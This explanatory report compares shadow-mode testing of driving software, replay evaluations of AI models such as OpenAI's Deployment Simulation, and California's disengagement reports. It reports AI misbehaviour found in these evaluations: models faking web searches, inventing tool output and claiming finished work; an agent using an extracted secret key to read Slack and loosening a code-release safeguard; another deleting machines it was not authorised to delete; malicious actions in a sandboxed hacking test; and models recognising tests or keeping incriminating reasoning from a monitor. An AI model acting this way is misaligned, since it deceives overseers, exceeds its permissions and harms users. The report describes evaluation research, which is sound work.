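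Small steering errors are hard to judge for the same reason. If the software points the car half a degree too far to the right at that speed, the car drifts 22 centimetres a second and reaches the edge of its lane in about four seconds. In shadow mode the human keeps the car in the middle, so engineers see only a half-degree error in each frame, and not whether the software would have corrected itself near the edge of the lane.

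### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well a network's errors on recorded drives predict its performance when it controls the car. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network size and training method. They measured how far each network's steering differed from an expert's on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips. Among the better-scoring half of the networks, the correlation between steering error and completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, so steering error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Two networks had similar steering errors, but one crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment, while the other finished most of its trips.

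The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers added images from cameras facing left and right, which gave the networks views away from the expert's path. An ordinary shadow-mode recording has few such views, because a competent driver rarely strays. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tries to supply them by adding synthetic images from positions near the recorded path. The method is meant as a compromise, because full simulation takes a lot of computing, and artists and engineers build most of the virtual worlds by hand.

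Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a conflict between open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark that builds 15-second simulations from 1,300 hours of real driving. In the open-loop test, a planner scores well if it predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. In the closed-loop test, the planner controls the simulated car and loses points for collisions, leaving the road or failing to make progress. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react according to simple rules. All scores run from 0 to 100.

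| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (small learned network) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (simple rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules plus short simulations) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus learned predictions) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open receives only the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles, but it predicts the human's path better than any other planner in the comparison. IDM, a rule over twenty years old for following the car in front at a safe distance, often differs from the human but drives much better than PDM-Open. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, reports a similar pattern and warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic follows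 similar rules. This advantage can't explain much of the result, though, because IDM scores almost the same when the traffic repeats its recorded movements.

PDM-Hybrid shows that an open-loop score can rise without any improvement in driving. It changes only the part of each PDM-Closed plan that is more than two seconds ahead. The simulator uses only the first two seconds to control the car, so the driving stayed the same while the open-loop score doubled. The human driver's path scores 100 by definition in the open-loop test, but it falls to 80 when other vehicles react, because it was suited to the traffic that was there at the time.

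The problem persists in newer research. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a more advanced network on longer routes in CARLA, and counted collisions and traffic offences as well as completed trips. Two measures that had correlations of about 0.65 in the 2018 study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 in this one. Aich and colleagues reached 0.69 by giving more weight to moments when the network was unsure, which they detected by running it several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. When they tested this method on a radio-controlled car in a pedestrian plaza, it was the best predictor of completed runs, but a plain average error was better at predicting the overall driving score.

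*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four recent planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. The link between open-loop and closed-loop scores weakened sharply once a simulation ran for longer than the planners predict ahead. This was partly because the simulator's images looked different from the training images, which the researchers could largely correct for. The bigger cause was that the planners are trained to match a whole recorded path, but in traffic a car carries out only the start of each plan and then makes a new one from wherever it has ended up. Adjustments that didn't require retraining improved closed-loop performance by up to 22%.

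Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and the exact correlations depend on which networks the researchers chose to compare. The studies also test average scores, whereas a developer using triggers looks at individual disagreements. These results are a strong reason not to treat a high rate of agreement as proof that software is ready to drive, but they are much weaker evidence against using shadow mode to find problems.

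### The human as the reference

Shadow mode uses the human driver as the standard for the software, but human drivers make mistakes. If a customer rolls through a stop sign where the software would have stopped, the system records a disagreement, and somebody has to watch the clip to find out that the software was right. Shared mistakes are a worse problem, because if the driver and the software both miss a cyclist, their behaviour matches and a trigger based on disagreement uploads nothing. Trained drivers would be a better reference, but a developer who relies on them gives up most of the mileage that makes a customer fleet attractive.

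Driving situations often have more than one right answer. Watanabe and Wolf (2018), in *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests for Autonomous Driving Intelligent Agent Assessment*, give the example of an obstacle ahead that suddenly stops, where braking and changing lanes may both be acceptable. Comparing the software's choice with a single "correct" action would count the other as an error. Watanabe and Wolf prefer to check whether the car breaks any safety constraint while carrying out a task, but this requires the software to be in control, at least in a simulator. The size of a disagreement also doesn't reliably indicate danger. Aich and colleagues point out that moving into the left lane may be safe when moving the same distance to the right would hit another car.

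Agreement also tends to be highest where driving is easiest. Codevilla and colleagues tested three existing networks on 1,816 real dashboard videos, checking whether each network chose to accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right when the driver did. The networks matched the driver about 90% of the time on straight stretches but only 32% to 51% of the time in turns. Turns are a small part of driving, so the networks still scored 78% to 83% overall, which hid most of that weakness.

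A network can match the driver while making little use of its cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* found this on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives with fairly simple scenes. Planners that received data such as the car's own speed relied mainly on it to predict the car's path. This works because a car going straight at 30 miles an hour will usually still be doing so a second later. Another billion ordinary miles would make the agreement rate more precise, but the rate would still mostly measure ordinary driving. Developers would learn more from separate rates for turns, merges and emergency braking.

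### What shadow mode can establish

Shadow mode is most reliable for questions whose answers don't depend on who is driving, such as whether there is a truck ahead. Watanabe and Wolf divide testing similarly, using real sensor recordings to test perception and a responsive environment to test decisions. Later frames in a recording often show the answer too, because a shape that was unclear at 100 metres is obvious at 20. According to Dynamically Typed, Tesla could also check its clips with human annotators, radar data and neural networks too large to run in a car.

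False alarms are nearly as easy to identify. If the software would have braked and the driver carried on without hitting anything, the braking was probably unnecessary. Tesla planned to use this reasoning in 2016, when it wanted cars to brake on radar alone. Radar may show a discarded drink can as a large obstacle, or a sign above a rise in the road as something the car is about to hit. At first, the cars would only note such objects. If several drivers passed one safely, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless objects at known locations. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would start braking gently, using full force only when a collision was about 99.99% certain. Starting gently made sense because shadow mode could not show how drivers behind would respond. The blog post describes a sensible method but gives no false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how well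 the method worked.

Missed braking is harder to judge. When the driver brakes and the software would not have braked at that moment, the driver may have been overcautious, or the software might have braked half a second later and still stopped in time.

Shadow mode also helps developers collect rare scenes. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla's engineers dealt with stop signs partly hidden by leaves. They knew the software detected these signs unreliably, partly because the boxes it drew around them flickered on and off. They trained a detector on the few examples they had, sent it to the fleet and got back tens of thousands of images, which they used to improve the system. Nobody had to judge whether the human had driven well or what would have happened with the software in control. But the engineers had to know about the problem before they could search for examples of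 it. A trigger based on disagreement can find scenes that nobody thought of, as long as the driver reacted and the software did not.

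## Testing AI agents on recorded work without letting them act

An AI agent is harder than a car to test in shadow mode, because it has to act to get information. A car's cameras keep receiving images whatever the software decides. An agent has to call a tool to find out what a customer bought, and its next step depends on the result. If engineers disconnected an agent from its tools, as they disconnect driving software from a car's steering, most agents would stop at the first call.

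If engineers left the tools connected, the replay would become a live test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a dilemma. The files, websites and databases that an agent's session depended on may have changed since, and rebuilding them exactly can be infeasible. But an unreleased model with access to the real ones could leak data or damage something during the test, which is the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI published the method in June 2026 as Deployment Simulation. The researchers tested it mainly on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and then on coding agents, using a second AI model to simulate the tools.

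### The five steps of Deployment Simulation

The researchers first pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeping only the conversation up to and including each message. The candidate model, which is awaiting release, then writes its own reply, but the user never sees it. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a report and then complained that one of the figures looked wrong. The candidate receives the request, the current model's summary and the complaint, and it answers the complaint.

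Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Fourth, the researchers add any important findings to their list, finalize the instructions for a grader (another language model, which labels each reply), and count the replies it flags. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000 for one kind of misbehaviour, the forecast for that kind is 20 per 100,000. Fifth, once the new model is in use, they run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the two rates.

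The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful replies, such as hateful content or encouragement of a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task.

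The team made its GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes, but its forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. It registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, shortly before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

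The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", which are real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only nine of the 20 categories. The other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model.

| Question | Cases | Deployment Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
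| Did it predict whether the rate would rise or fall? | Changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | Challenging prompts: 7 of 13 |
| | All changes | 20 of 27 | Challenging prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Was its GPT-5.4 rate the closer one? | Changes of at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | Unchanged rates: 3 of 11 |
| | All categories | 11 of 20 | Unchanged rates: 9 of 20 |

The result of 12 of 13 against 7 of 13 is good but less decisive than it looks. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective forecasts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where those prompts produced no failures in any model, so the prediction was always no change. Without the extremism cases, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

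On average, the simulation scored no better than the assumption of unchanged rates on the team's registered measure, although it came closer in slightly more than half of the categories. Many rates hardly moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made that assumption hard to beat. The simulation did better in categories where rates moved a lot, and those are the cases a developer most needs to know about. But a developer learns which rates moved only after the release, so this doesn't help much in deciding when to trust a forecast.

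OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst forecast, wrong by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate with GPT-5.2 had been 11 per 100,000. The simulation predicted it would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

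To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates, apart from chance, must have come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their test replies passed through different software from the replies users receive, and they say they have since fixed this.

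The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running it then. That is encouraging, but it is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. No new kinds of misbehaviour turned up in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so that release didn't test the audit further.

OpenAI has since used the method for other launches. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it had the new model replay recent GPT-5.4 conversations. But OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much. The fifth step works only if developers keep the measurement unchanged long enough to repeat it, which is awkward while they are still improving it.

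### How often models recognise a replay

A recorded conversation has an advantage over an invented test because its opening came from a real user. The researchers measured how this affects test recognition in three ways. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested for good behaviour and, separately, for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

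| Measure | Real use | Simulated | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The ordinary tests ranged from a mathematics competition to scenarios that give the model an incentive to deceive someone. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real conversations as tests, the user was often testing the model's abilities or asking for homework help.

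These figures are probably the best argument for replay, which removes most of the clues that let a model recognise a test. However, they come from ChatGPT conversations. An agent also sees the results of its tool calls, so a replay has to make those results convincing too.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They chose sessions where they could recover the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 for the final turn of each session. A typical session can include hundreds of tool calls, and whenever GPT-5.5 called a tool, another model wrote a simulated result.

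A tool simulator with no other information has to invent the contents of files it has never seen, so the researchers gave it four aids. When the new agent asks to run a project's automated checks, for example, the simulator can return the recorded result if the original agent ran the same command. This also reproduces accidents such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. If the new agent has edited a different line of code first, the recorded result no longer applies, but the simulator can actually run the checks in a sealed copy of the code as it stood at the time.

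The other two aids supply information that isn't in that copy. If the agent looks up a bug report, the simulator can search a database of past tool calls from other sessions for examples of what such reports usually look like. The simulator can also query the real service through a read-only connection, which lets it fetch the report but not change it.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one, so it would be wrong half the time if the simulation were perfect. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Each aid they tested seemed to help by itself.

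This shows that the results looked right to that judge, but they could still have been wrong. An invented log file can look ordinary yet lack the error message that would have made a real agent stop. A different check, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, provides better evidence. OpenAI reports that the model's rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the rates in real use.

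OpenAI has also checked one coding forecast against later use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the company's monitoring of internal use found an increase of similar size. But some of the replayed sessions came from employees already working with a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so live use had begun before the forecast was complete.

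The most recent result, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), comes from having GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replay the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to find out why an app was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access key from the running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra edited a safeguard against releasing unreviewed code to allow an exception.

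The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to put down to chance, but it should be read with caution because Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Because several models had produced the original sessions, OpenAI prefers to measure realism by how often the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one. This happened 42.6% of the time, which is fairly close to half. General reasoning about grading or monitoring was also about as common in the simulation as in real use. Still, the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% suggests that agents recognise a replay more easily than chat models do.

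The other reason is that the monitor used the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found elsewhere in its testing that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing misbehaviour.

Simulated tools also allow tests of invented scenarios that would be too dangerous to try for real. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool, so Astra couldn't reach anything outside the test. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might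 be fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

### Sorting a refund agent's actions

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund because a pair of shoes is too small. The record shows that the old agent looked up the order, saw that the shoes had cost $60, and refunded the money. In the replay, the new agent first looks up the same order, and the tester gives it the recorded result. The new agent then checks whether the customer has sent the shoes back. The old agent never checked this, so the record has no result, but the tester could find one in a copy of the shop's database from that day.

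Next, the new agent emails the customer to ask whether they would rather have a larger size. Nobody sent that email in the original case, so the record contains no reply. The tester can stop there and judge only the email. A language model could play the customer, but then the test shows how the agent deals with a simulated customer, who may well be more patient than the real one. Using the customer's next recorded message would be worse, because in it the customer thanks the shop for a refund that the new agent hasn't made.

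How far a tester can follow an agent therefore depends on whether the agent's action only reads information, changes something the shop can change back, or does something nobody can undo.

| Action | Examples | Source of the tool's result | What a shadow run can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Looking up an order, checking a delivery | The record, or a copy of the data from that day | Whether the agent finds the right facts and understands them |
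| Reversible write | Adding a note, putting an order on hold | A copy of the system that stores the change | Whether the change is correct, and whether the agent notices and repairs a mistake |
| Irreversible act | Sending an email, paying a supplier | A fake confirmation | What the agent would have done and to whom, but not how anyone would have responded |

Reads are the easiest actions to replay, but they aren't always harmless. Astra used the secret key only to read messages. A request to an outside website can also carry private data in the address, so a tester who allows live reads has to restrict where they go. Live reads also return current information rather than what was there when the work was recorded. If the customer has since received the refund, the agent may conclude there is nothing left to do.

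For reversible writes, the agent needs a copy of the system that saves its changes, such as the sealed copy of the code in OpenAI's study. If the agent puts an order on hold and receives only a fake confirmation, it may look up the order to check. The recorded result would show the order as still active, and the agent might try again or report a fault that exists only in the test. Even a copy that saves changes leaves out what the shop's real system would trigger elsewhere, such as a warehouse worker seeing the hold and putting the box back on the shelf.

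Whether an action can be reversed also depends on circumstances. The shop can cancel an order to a supplier until the van leaves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes a real session in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. Deleting a working copy is easy to reverse if someone has saved the work elsewhere, but a tester who classifies actions by command name would miss that difference. It seems safer to treat an action as irreversible unless the tester has checked that it can be undone.

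For irreversible acts, a shadow run shows little beyond the agent's decision, but that is still useful. If the agent would have sent $600 instead of $60, or sent it to the wrong customer, the tester can see the error in the tool call before any money moves. The tester can also check whether the agent would have asked for permission. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask, for example before certain messages and purchases. In deliberately difficult tests in realistic workplace software, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. In a replay, though, the record contains no answer to a new request for permission, just as it contained none to the email about shoe sizes.

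### One turn at a time

Deployment Simulation replaces only one turn, which is everything the model does between a user's message and its final reply. For a coding agent, that may be a lot of work, but the replay starts from a situation the old model created and ends before the user reacts.

Replaying each turn from the old agent's record hides errors that build up over several turns. Suppose the new agent would misread an order number in its second turn and continue with the wrong order until the eighth. A replay of the second turn would reveal the mistake, but a replay of the eighth would start from the old agent's correct reading, so the new agent would probably carry on correctly. Shadow mode hides driving software's small steering errors in a similar way, because a human is steering the car.

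*The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* (2026), a practitioner's essay, argues that shadow runs are therefore only a more expensive version of testing on a fixed set of examples. It concedes that they use real, current requests, but says they record only the new model's first reply, not the conversation that would have followed. This seems right if the developer wants to know whether customers would get what they came for. It is less convincing for the misbehaviour that OpenAI counts, much of which is visible in a single reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, and their forecasts did not meaningfully improve.

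That finding may not hold for agents that work for hours. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents with it, and later wrote that evaluations are most useful when they match real sessions in length as well as in the mix of tasks. The company was concerned that a series of steps can cause harm even if each step looks acceptable.

Recordings also go out of date, because people give a more capable agent harder work than they gave its predecessor. In the OpenAI data, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week with a single model than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues, whose own study drew on a longer period, conclude that developers should probably replay their most recent conversations.

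### Rare failures

Replay can find only failures that the sampled conversations trigger. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but an agent with many users could produce it every week.

The coding replays are smaller, so they provide weaker evidence. The monitor did not flag Astra or Sol at its highest level, which covers misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, with no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, even if the monitor never misses a case.

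Developers could replay risky conversations more often than they occur and then correct the measured rates for the oversampling, as engineers do with dangerous cut-ins in driving simulations. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. It would help with rare failures on familiar kinds of task, but if a new agent has a tool that the old one lacked, old conversations may never lead it to use that tool, however often they are replayed. OpenAI still uses testers who deliberately try to provoke failures and presents replay as an addition to their work.

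### Private records and public substitutes

Replay is realistic because it uses real people's conversations. For the ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it automatically removed account details and other identifying information. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that build their own products on its models. These exclusions protect privacy, but they also remove many of the settings where agents handle valuable accounts. The sample would most likely not include an online shop's refund agent, for example.

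A shop could replay its own records instead, but it would have to remove names and addresses without breaking the task. If it replaces a customer's email address in the message but not in the order database, the agent's search will fail, and the test will measure how the agent handles a missing customer.

Outside researchers usually have no such records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each of about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with real-world misalignment rates that only OpenAI could see.

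The public data worked better than its age would suggest. Across 19 categories, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the rates themselves varied by a factor of about ten thousand. The replay also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the original replies came from older models that predate the problem. In a comparison by Williams and colleagues, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

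Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs evidence of uncertainty that the model left out of its answer.

The public data are much less useful for agents. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agent work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. An outside auditor would need a public collection of agent sessions that includes tool results, and removing private information from those would be much harder than removing it from short chats.

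Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri for the 11 models that appeared in both. Petri is an automated tool from Anthropic that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The researchers aren't sure why the rankings matched. Both methods may detect a general tendency that extends to dangerous situations, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, could have favoured other OpenAI models.

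### Shadow runs at other companies

Companies that use AI models in their own products can run a new version beside the current one on live requests. This avoids testing on outdated data, but the new version's messages aren't sent, so it still can't receive replies to them. At the "proactive" level of its guidance, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends such runs for every significant release of an agent, but it doesn't report any results from them.

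In *ADLC Stage 3, Testing (Shadow + A/B)*, the software company Bizzi describes its own testing procedure. It copies live requests to both the current and new versions of an agent, records the new version's output without showing it to users, and compares the two on agreement, speed, cost and safety. Bizzi reports that its test suite missed most of the faults that new versions introduced, and that it found them either in shadow runs or after giving the new version to as few as 1% of users. It gives no figures and doesn't separate the results of the two methods, so readers can't tell how many of those faults it found before the new version could affect anyone.

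## Disengagement reports and why California dropped them

Shadow mode can't show how traffic responds to driving software, so developers let the software control a car on public roads with a test driver behind the wheel. A disengagement occurs when the driver or the software ends autonomous driving and the car switches to human control. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to submit annual disengagement reports and published them. On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted rules that replaced these reports with other measures.

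### What companies had to report

The old rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads to file a report by January 1 each year. The report covered the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company had to state the type of road, whether the car had a driver at the time, and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended the autonomous driving. It also had to describe the cause in language a non-technical reader could follow. On the form, California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), the company had to enter each car's total disengagements and its autonomous miles month by month.

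The rule counted a switch to human driving only if "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or if "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to take control immediately. For a car without a test driver, it counted a deactivation if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

The word "requires" left a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a test car approaches a cyclist and starts to slow a little later than the test driver would have, so the driver takes over and brakes. The wording allowed one company to report this because its driver believed the car was unsafe, and another to conclude that safe operation had not required the takeover because a simulation showed the software would have stopped in time. The word "detected" had a similar weakness, because a company whose software failed to detect its own faults had fewer of them to report.

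*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. It gives the example of Waymo, which simulated what would have happened without the takeover and disregarded cases in which nothing bad would have happened.

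The first seven companies, including Google, Tesla and Nissan, had to file disengagement reports by January 1, 2016. According to Automotive Fleet, Google's cars had by then driven 424,331 autonomous miles on public roads, mostly in the suburbs around Mountain View. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier study that counted 159,840 disengagements in 3.67 million miles between September 2014 and November 2018, or one every 23 miles. But two companies accounted for about 147,000 of those disengagements, so the average is a poor guide to the other companies' rates.

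In the last full period, from December 2024 to November 2025, test cars drove more than 9 million miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That figure leaves out private roads, other states, simulation and driver-assistance systems below Level 3. It also leaves out commercial service, because companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit. Cars dropped out of the data when a company moved them from testing to commercial service, so the reports covered less and less of the most mature fleets, which Californians were also most likely to meet on the street.

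### The case for the reports

In 2020, hardly any state besides California required companies to report anything about their tests on public roads, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), an article from the law firm Fenwick. The article strongly criticizes disengagement reports but concedes that people often treated them as the only source of information on self-driving cars. Companies otherwise published little beyond footage of controlled demonstrations and annual safety reports that read like promotional material.

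The reports also included mileage, which companies don't have to give the federal regulator. Anyone could look up how many autonomous miles a company's test vehicles had driven in California each month and compare the figures with what the company said elsewhere.

Because companies filed the same kind of report every year, readers could follow one company over time. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, a study of the reports from 2014 to 2017, analysed trends, the average distance driven before a failure and the events that triggered takeovers, although it called the data fragmented. Consumer Watchdog, a consumer advocacy group, used the reports in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* to argue that the cars still needed a human who could take control when the technology failed.

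A modest reading of the data is enough to support that argument. If a company's own test drivers often take over because they think it necessary, the company has not yet shown that the car can drive without them. Ranking companies by their disengagement rates is much harder to justify, and the DMV said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### Why the numbers were hard to read

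The companies that had to file the reports disliked them. Fenwick quotes Waymo's complaint that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, and a San Francisco company's chief executive who called the reports "woefully inadequate". Independent analysis supports much of this criticism, though companies have a motive to attack a metric that makes them look bad.

Khan and colleagues counted 8,216 disengagements in the 2022 reports and 6,562 in the 2023 reports, a drop of about a fifth. The drop was entirely due to Apple, which filed about 73% of the 2022 total and 49% of the 2023 total. Apple's count fell from roughly 6,000 to 3,200, while the other companies' combined count rose from about 2,200 to 3,400. The statewide drop is therefore weak evidence that the technology improved, and without mileage it's impossible to tell whether the other companies' cars got worse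 or just drove more.

The descriptions of causes were often too vague to be useful. Khan and colleagues found only 238 distinct descriptions among the 8,216 reports for 2022, because companies reused the same wording. There were 304 in 2023, and Bosch, a newcomer, wrote 137 of them. Fenwick found that Toyota Research Institute described nearly all of its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", a phrase that could cover almost anything. Other companies wrote "perception discrepancy", which could mean a precautionary takeover or an extremely dangerous software error.

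Khan and colleagues sorted the reports by cause and found that the mix changed sharply in one year. Faulty planning, in which the software chooses a bad path or manoeuvre, fell from 30% of disengagements to 9%. Faulty prediction of what other road users would do rose from 19% to 30%. These shifts may partly reflect better planning software, but Khan and colleagues also point to companies joining and leaving, changes in how much the remaining ones drove, and changes in how they described events.

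Easy roads also make a system look better. Suppose a car needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 500 miles on city streets. If its developer splits 10,000 test miles equally between the two, the car will have about ten takeovers. If the developer drives 9,000 of those miles on freeways, it will have about three with the same software. Readers couldn't correct for this, because the reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles. The mix varied. Khan and colleagues found that the share of disengagements on ordinary streets fell from 60% in 2022 to 24% in 2023.

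According to Fenwick, some people in the industry accused competitors of making their test routes easier over time to give the appearance of progress. The article gives no evidence that any company did this. It also describes how the numbers could mislead innocently. A company might test its newest, most faulty software near its California headquarters and report many disengagements, while an older version ran smoothly in a commercial service in Arizona.

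### One system, two takeover policies

The disengagement rate also depends on what a company tells its test drivers to do. Suppose two companies test identical software on the same roads for 100,000 miles each. In each test, the software does something 1,000 times that would make an attentive driver uneasy, such as braking late or drifting towards a parked van. Without intervention, it would recover in 980 of those cases and hit something in the other 20.

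The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, so they take over all 1,000 times and nothing gets hit. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are almost sure that a collision is coming. They take over 38 times, in 20 harmless cases that looked bad and 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. They wait too long in the other two dangerous cases.

| | Take over when in doubt | Wait until almost sure |
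|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 1,000 | 38 |
| Miles per takeover | 100 | About 2,600 |
| Collisions | 0 | 2 |

If a newspaper ranks the companies by miles per takeover, the second looks 26 times better, even though its software is the same and its testing is more dangerous.

Real test drivers seem to be closer to the first policy. In the 2022 and 2023 reports, humans started an average of 86% of disengagements, and Khan and colleagues say that in many of these cases the drivers acted out of caution because their companies had told them to take over if they had any doubt. That instruction is right for public safety, but it made a company's published figures look worse, and a company could have risen in the rankings by telling its drivers to be a little more patient.

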